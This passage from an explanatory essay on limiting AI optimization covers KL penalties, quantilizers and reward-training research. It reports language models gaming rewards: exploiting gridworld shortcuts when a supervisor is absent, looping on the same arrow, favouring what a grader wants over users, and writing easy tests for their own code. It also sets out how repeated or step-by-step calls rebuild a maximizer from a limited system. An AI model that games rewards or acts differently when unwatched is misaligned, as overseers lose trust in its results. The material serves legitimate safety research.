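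Their explanation is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own answers. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p. If training kept only the correct answers, in their existing proportions, the new policy would be ln(1/p) nats from the old one. For p = 0.25, that is about 1.4 nats, the smallest distance possible for a policy that always answers correctly. Supervised fine-tuning can instead teach the model a solution in an unfamiliar style. If the model would have written that solution once in a million attempts, a policy that always writes it is about 13.8 nats from the old one.

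*FIPO* summarizes a related finding by Meng and colleagues, who compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Next-token probabilities were identical in over 98% of generation steps. Training had changed the models' behaviour at a small number of critical tokens.

This can be reconciled with DAPO's remark about moving far from the initial model. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens and its probabilities change at 2% of them, by an average of one nat. The change averages only 0.02 nats per token over the whole response, but it totals 200 nats, enough to make a very rare response common.

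On-policy training also keeps a model close to its starting point only as far as the reward allows. In the trading example, the smallest move that guarantees the highest profit is 6.9 nats, and it makes the model choose plan E every time. Training tends to preserve behaviour that the reward neither encourages nor discourages, but not reliably. When GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a model equally for answering 1 or 2, most ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the two answers.

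### Reward hacking in small text worlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested what strong reward training does when the visible reward differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers want. They adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017, for language models to play through text. In Absent Supervisor, the visible reward penalizes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always penalizes it. In Boat Race, the model earns points for stepping on arrows in the right direction, while the hidden score rewards progress around the track.

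Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score, without a comparable gap between the two measures. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model got about 25 points of visible reward and 10 points on the hidden score in two of three Absent Supervisor runs. The 14-billion-parameter model got about 40 and 25. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower for the larger model, but these rounded figures give a difference of 15 points for both models. The larger model's run also ended before it had fully converged.

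In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step on and off the same arrow. Their visible reward reached about 22, while their hidden score stayed near zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model not trained on the game, completed laps and got about 24 points of visible reward and 48 on the hidden score. The visible reward therefore hardly distinguished the two strategies. A KL penalty towards a model that already completed laps might have preserved that behaviour. A penalty towards the smaller models' own starting behaviour could do little, because completed laps never appeared in their samples.

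Çağatan and Zhao used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in every training run. This weak penalty did not prevent the gap, and they did not test whether a stronger one would. They also tried a bonus for more random output. A small bonus left the exploits in place, and a larger one made the models incoherent. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and more precise credit for individual steps also failed to remove the exploits.

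Some of the failures may have occurred because the prompts did not explain the aim of each game. When the researchers told another untrained model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without instructions.

### Learning to please the grader

A model can exploit a particular flaw in a reward without having any general tendency to pursue reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) tested for the general tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

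This comparison measures the effect of further reinforcement learning. It does not test the effect of a KL penalty, because it compares stages of the same run rather than runs with different penalties.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during such training. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, since every training environment provides a reward. This suggests that adding more kinds of tasks could strengthen reward-seeking even if no single task rewards it unusually well. The prediction does not address whether keeping a model close to its base would slow the spread of such traits.

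### The KL penalty against other remedies

Direct comparisons in 2026 suggest that a KL penalty helps, but less than some more targeted methods. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the formula for the KL penalty's target distribution in reverse, to estimate the reward that would explain how a fine-tuned model's responses differ from its base model's. They split this estimated reward into features, such as a tendency to add unnecessary caveats, and identified those unusually active in known examples of reward hacking. Then they trained the model further with a penalty on those features.

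The first two columns of scores in the table come from a test with a known gold reward, and the last two come from a test of excessive caution.

| Method | Gold reward | Proxy minus gold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward alone | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Penalty on identified features | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

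The KL penalty raised the gold reward. This is consistent with the earlier comparison to early stopping, because Beigi and colleagues did not compare policies at equal KL. They report only one penalty strength, β = 0.02, so a better-tuned penalty might have done better. Their own method also penalizes KL divergence from the fine-tuned model it is repairing. The method needs a small set of known hacked examples, perhaps 100 to 500, which limits its use against exploits that nobody has noticed.

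*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically resetting the reference model gave better results than a fixed KL penalty, a weaker penalty from the start, or a penalty that weakened over time. The last comparison is the most informative because reducing the penalty coefficient β to β/i in round i leads, in theory, to the same policy as resetting the reference. Resets still did better, perhaps because they kept each round close to a region where the reward model had been accurate. The training path can therefore matter as well as the target distribution, although a long enough series of resets would still end at plan E.

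That work also proposes gradient regularization, which steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model's weights have little effect on the objective. The evidence for it is mixed. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on maths problems that contained a deliberate loophole. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a 3-billion-parameter model was exploiting the loophole within about 50 steps. Its true reward, measured on problems without the loophole, was 0.19 after one pass through the data and zero after two. With gradient regularization, it was 0.39 after one pass but still zero after two.

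Their own method limits the directions in which training can change the weights. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples and found the main directions in which its weights moved. During reinforcement learning, they kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. With five directions, the true reward was still 0.53 after two passes. This also keeps the model close to something trusted, but it constrains changes to the weights instead of the output probabilities.

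Every run in this experiment, including those that failed, had a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty this weak does not prevent reward hacking, but it did not test a much stronger one.

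## Long tasks, lost capability and the pull back to maximization

An agent on a long task may make thousands of choices. Even if each choice stays close to trusted behaviour, the whole series can be something no trusted person would do. Limits strict enough to prevent this may also rule out much of what makes the agent useful.

### Six unusual moves in a row

Suppose crashing the market takes six moves in a row, such as borrowing a little more each day. Traders make each move one time in ten, whatever they did before, so they make all six one time in a million. If each move is also the most profitable one available that day, a system that quantilizes each day's choice with q = 0.1 makes it every time and always crashes the market. Someone who checked the moves one by one would see only things that traders do regularly.

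In general, quantilizing each of T steps separately only limits the density ratio of the whole sequence to (1/q)^T. With q = 0.1, this limit reaches a million after six steps, so it no longer bounds the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster. KL divergence adds across steps instead of multiplying, but the effect is the same. Each step can add 2.3 nats, for a total of 13.8 after six steps. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor total KL divergence, following their tests with longer conversations.

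The limit does not weaken in this way when the decisions are separate and their costs add up. If a system makes 100 unrelated trades, and no trade affects which plans are available later, its expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the traders' for each trade, and therefore also in total. In the example of the five plans, the traders' expected hidden cost over 100 trades is 11 points, and the quantilizer's at q = 0.1 is 110. The harm still accumulates, however. The traders have about a 10% chance of crashing the market at least once in 100 trades, and the quantilizer has a 63% chance.

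For connected decisions, designers can keep the factor at 1/q by quantilizing over whole plans. The system draws complete six-day plans from the traders' behaviour, including how they would react to news, and picks one from the top tenth. The plan that crashes the market then has a probability of at most one in 100,000. But if a good plan also needs six choices from the top tenth, only one plan in a million qualifies, and the system has to draw about a million plans to find one. If it chose step by step, it could find a similar plan with about ten draws a day, or 60 in all, because that method allows a much larger density ratio.

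Designers could also divide one overall limit among the steps. To keep the total density ratio below 10 over 100 steps, each step would need a q of about 0.977, so the system could discard only the worst 2.3% of its options each time. If the designers can tell which one or two choices matter most, it would usually be better to use the whole limit on those and have the system imitate the traders at the other steps.

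### The price of a rare good plan

The same arithmetic limits what a quantilizer can achieve on a single choice. Let g be the base probability of a useful plan and d the base probability of a disaster. The quantilizer picks the useful plan with probability at most g/q, so to succeed with probability s it needs q to be no more than g/s. Its guarantee against the disaster is d/q, which is then no better than

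s · d / g.

If the useful plan has a base probability of one in a billion, a quantilizer that finds it half the time needs q to be at most two in a billion. A disaster that is just as rare could then also happen half the time, depending on how the proxy scores it. The quantilizer never picks the disaster if it scores worse than everything in the top fraction. But if the disaster scores better than the useful plan, a quantilizer with q at one in a billion picks it every time.

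*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a system that imitates a random good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both behaviors are rare in the base distribution.

By the same formula, the trade-off is mild when the disaster is much rarer than the useful plan. If it is a thousand times rarer, the quantilizer can find the useful plan half the time while the disaster's probability stays below 0.05%. Such a ratio could be realistic for deliberate harm. Suppose only one person in a billion has the skill to design a certain drug, and one in a thousand of those people would use the skill to make a poison. Selecting for skill makes both outcomes more common but leaves their ratio at a thousand to one. Accidents are harder to rule out this way. The post's example is a well-meaning biologist whose excellent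 invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely. That plan takes the same skill and good intentions as a harmless one, so it may be nearly as common.

The counter-case also depends on limiting the density ratio rather than the KL divergence. If a policy always chooses a plan that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base distribution, its KL divergence from that distribution is 20.7 nats. Another policy with the same KL divergence could cause a disaster about 77% of the time, even if the disaster had a one-in-a-trillion chance under the base distribution.

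### Does reward training add new abilities?

How much capability a limit removes in practice depends on how rare useful behaviour is in the base model. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using maths and coding problems whose answers can be checked automatically.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at each problem. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on the training problems.

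| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

Training made correct answers much more frequent but slightly reduced the number of problems that the model could solve at all. On held-out problems from the same set, the share it could solve at all fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model could solve 23 and the trained model 19, all of which the base model could also solve. Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's advantage, since it produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for most of the hard problems it solved. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

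If this explanation is complete, a model can stay close to the base model and lose little capability. Making it always give an answer that the base model gives once in 256 attempts takes a density ratio of 256, or 5.5 nats. With the density ratio capped at 256, a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the base model would still have less than a 0.03% chance.

The theoretical argument on this side is that reward training learns only from successes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that a family of algorithms can make no progress if the base model never answers correctly. But when a language model seems never to answer correctly, its correct answers are usually just too rare to appear in the samples, and there are ways around that.

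One way is to give partial credit. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming puzzles in an invented language. The model initially solved none of them in 128 attempts each, and training that rewarded only complete solutions did not help. They then rewarded the model for each test its program passed, and after this warm-up rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The base model had failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems, so its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000. At that rate, a density-ratio limit of 100 would have kept the trained model's success rate below about 2%.

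A model can also build a new ability out of old ones. If it gets each step right 30% of the time, it completes a five-step chain only 0.24% of the time, but raising each step to 70% raises the whole chain to 17% (*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models only on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, and success on chains of two to five operations closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps. They regard completing the longer chains as a new ability, although a model with a 0.24% success rate would still have about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts.

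The same multiplication turns six ordinary moves into a market crash. Each step becomes only 2.3 times as likely, but the whole chain becomes 69 times as likely. An overall density-ratio limit of 10 would limit success on the whole chain to 2.4%. The base model also has to be good enough at the individual steps before training. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that if it isn't, training can get stuck even on very simple tasks, because a correct choice at one step then hardly improves the final reward.

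*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a new procedure. The researchers trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, then rewarded it for reducing a string to the right final letter. The hardest problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the 256-token limit, and the original model solved none of 32 such problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reward training, the model could solve problems of this kind within 16 attempts because it had learned to merge steps. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it could rewrite "bae" directly as "a".

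They also trained a model to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first, then stopped improving and made many invalid rewrites, because copying a successful attempt also copies any mistakes in it. Developers who train a model on its highest-scoring samples, as an easy substitute for a quantilizer, could have the same problem.

Two studies from June 2026 help to reconcile these results. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training lets the model solve some previously unsolved problems, but it stops solving a larger number of others. Some of the gains could be luck, since the base model has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts at a problem it solves once in 500 attempts on average. But when they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the share of problems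 solved within 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models and found that ordinary reward training lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. When they showed each model a teacher's solutions to a few problems at the edge of its ability before reward training, and repeated this over three rounds, the share rose to 9.8 points above the base models'. In this case the demonstrations changed what the model could learn from reward, so designers would have to trust the teacher as well as the base model.

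The evidence suggests that ordinary training recipes mostly make existing abilities more frequent, while special recipes can add abilities that the base model almost never shows. Limiting optimization therefore sacrifices little capability under ordinary recipes but a great deal under special ones. All these experiments used fairly small open models, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change their result.

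Their test of a KL penalty does not settle how much staying close to the original model helps, because the coefficient of 0.001 was too weak to show what a stronger penalty would do. The penalized model did about as well with one attempt as a model trained without a penalty, but much worse with 128 attempts. In theorem-proving experiments, Kruszewski and colleagues found that a strong penalty instead preserved the model's range.

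### Is limited optimization worth its cost?

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that satisficers and quantilizers restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, which significantly reduces performance. They therefore don't expect the safety benefits of either method to justify the lost performance. A developer who accepted weaker performance might also lose users to one who didn't.

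They are more hopeful about limiting how far ahead an agent optimizes. Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then writes code to pass them. Ordinary training rewards it for writing easy tests. Under myopic optimization with approval, an overseer rewards tests that look useful, and success at the coding stage never counts towards that reward. Optimization within each stage can be strong, but the agent has no incentive to set up an exploit in one stage and use it in another. This directly addresses the problem of harmful sequences, although a very capable agent could still exploit the overseer's approval.

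*MONA* (2025), which proposed this method, adds that KL penalties and quantilizers are hard to tune, especially if developers can't detect reward hacking.

The best argument against DeepMind's judgment is that quantilizers may lose little capability where a little selection is enough. Shah and colleagues report no measurements of this loss, though they say elsewhere in the document that developers should measure such trade-offs in realistic settings. Chen and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison. The second column of scores shows how often at least one of the base model's two attempts is correct, which is the score that best-of-2 sampling would achieve with a perfect checker.

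| Benchmark | Base model, one attempt | Base model, two attempts | After GRPO, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 76.2% | 77.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 11.4% | 10.8% |

Best-of-2 at most doubles the probability of any output, yet it almost matches the trained model on two benchmarks and beats it on the third. It uses twice as much computation per answer and needs a reliable checker at the time of use, which many tasks lack. The same experiments suggest that stopping training early sacrifices little one-attempt accuracy. On average over two difficult benchmarks, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised one-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

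Developers also don't have to apply the same limit to every task. They could let a system search without limit for a proof that a computer will check, and apply a strict limit only when the system moves money or changes other people's systems. As base models improve, good plans become more common in their output, so a given task needs less selection, provided that the better base model is still trustworthy.

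If the proxy is bad, performance on it is the wrong standard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its model, that a sufficiently capable maximizer causes a catastrophe unless the designers specify its reward in astronomical detail, doing worse than a policy that knows nothing about the reward and maintains present performance. But for any given level of detail, some proxy leads to better results than today's if the KL penalty is strong enough. This result, which the paper calls "Goldilocks' law", shows that a useful middle setting exists for some proxy, but not necessarily for the one a designer has, and the proxy in the trading example had no such setting.

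DeepMind's judgment therefore seems right for a general agent that must find plans its base model would almost never produce. It is much less convincing for tasks the base model already does fairly often, and for a few dangerous kinds of action where developers can accept some loss of performance.

### Rebuilding a maximizer from outside

Even if developers accept the loss of capability, users may not. Armstrong feared that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximizer, but users can get much the same result without changing the system, by asking for many answers and keeping the best.

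Suppose a user asks a quantilizer with q = 0.1 for 100 trading plans and carries out the most profitable one. Each plan has a 1% chance of being plan E, so the user ends up with plan E 63% of the time, and the expected true utility is about −62. In general, each individual answer still meets the developer's limit of 1/q on the density ratio, but keeping the best of m answers raises the limit to m/q for the answer the user acts on.

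Repeated calls are harmful here because the user ranks the plans by the same flawed proxy. A user who could recognize a market crash in a plan's description would discard plan E and almost always get plan D, the best of the five. More calls therefore help only if the user's judgment is better than the proxy, and otherwise do harm.

Simple repetition is also slow. A user would need around 100 million calls to find a one-in-a-billion plan with q = 0.1. Building a plan step by step is much faster. If the user asks for ten suggestions at each of six steps, keeps the highest-scoring one and continues from there, the limit on the density ratio grows to 100⁶, or a trillion, after 60 calls. Software that runs a model as an agent could do this automatically.

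A developer could count all of a user's calls against one limit, but users could open several accounts or combine models from different companies. The developer could also give the same answer whenever a user repeats a question, but the user could reword it. These measures make rebuilding a maximizer harder but not impossible.

Developers can undo their own limits in a similar way. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested training a model on its own outputs, so that the pretty good biologist it imitates gradually gets better. No single request would go far beyond what the model already does. But if developers keep the best tenth of outputs in each round and use the result as the next base distribution, after nine rounds an output can be up to a billion times as likely as it was originally. The post's author thought this might be better than asking directly for superhuman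 research, but found it plausible that a continuous path leads from an average human to a very dangerous model.

Demski and Garrabrant compare the temptation to a knob. Turning it seems to improve performance, but the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning. A developer who has never seen plan E has no reason to stop turning the knob, and a competitor's higher profits are a reason to continue.
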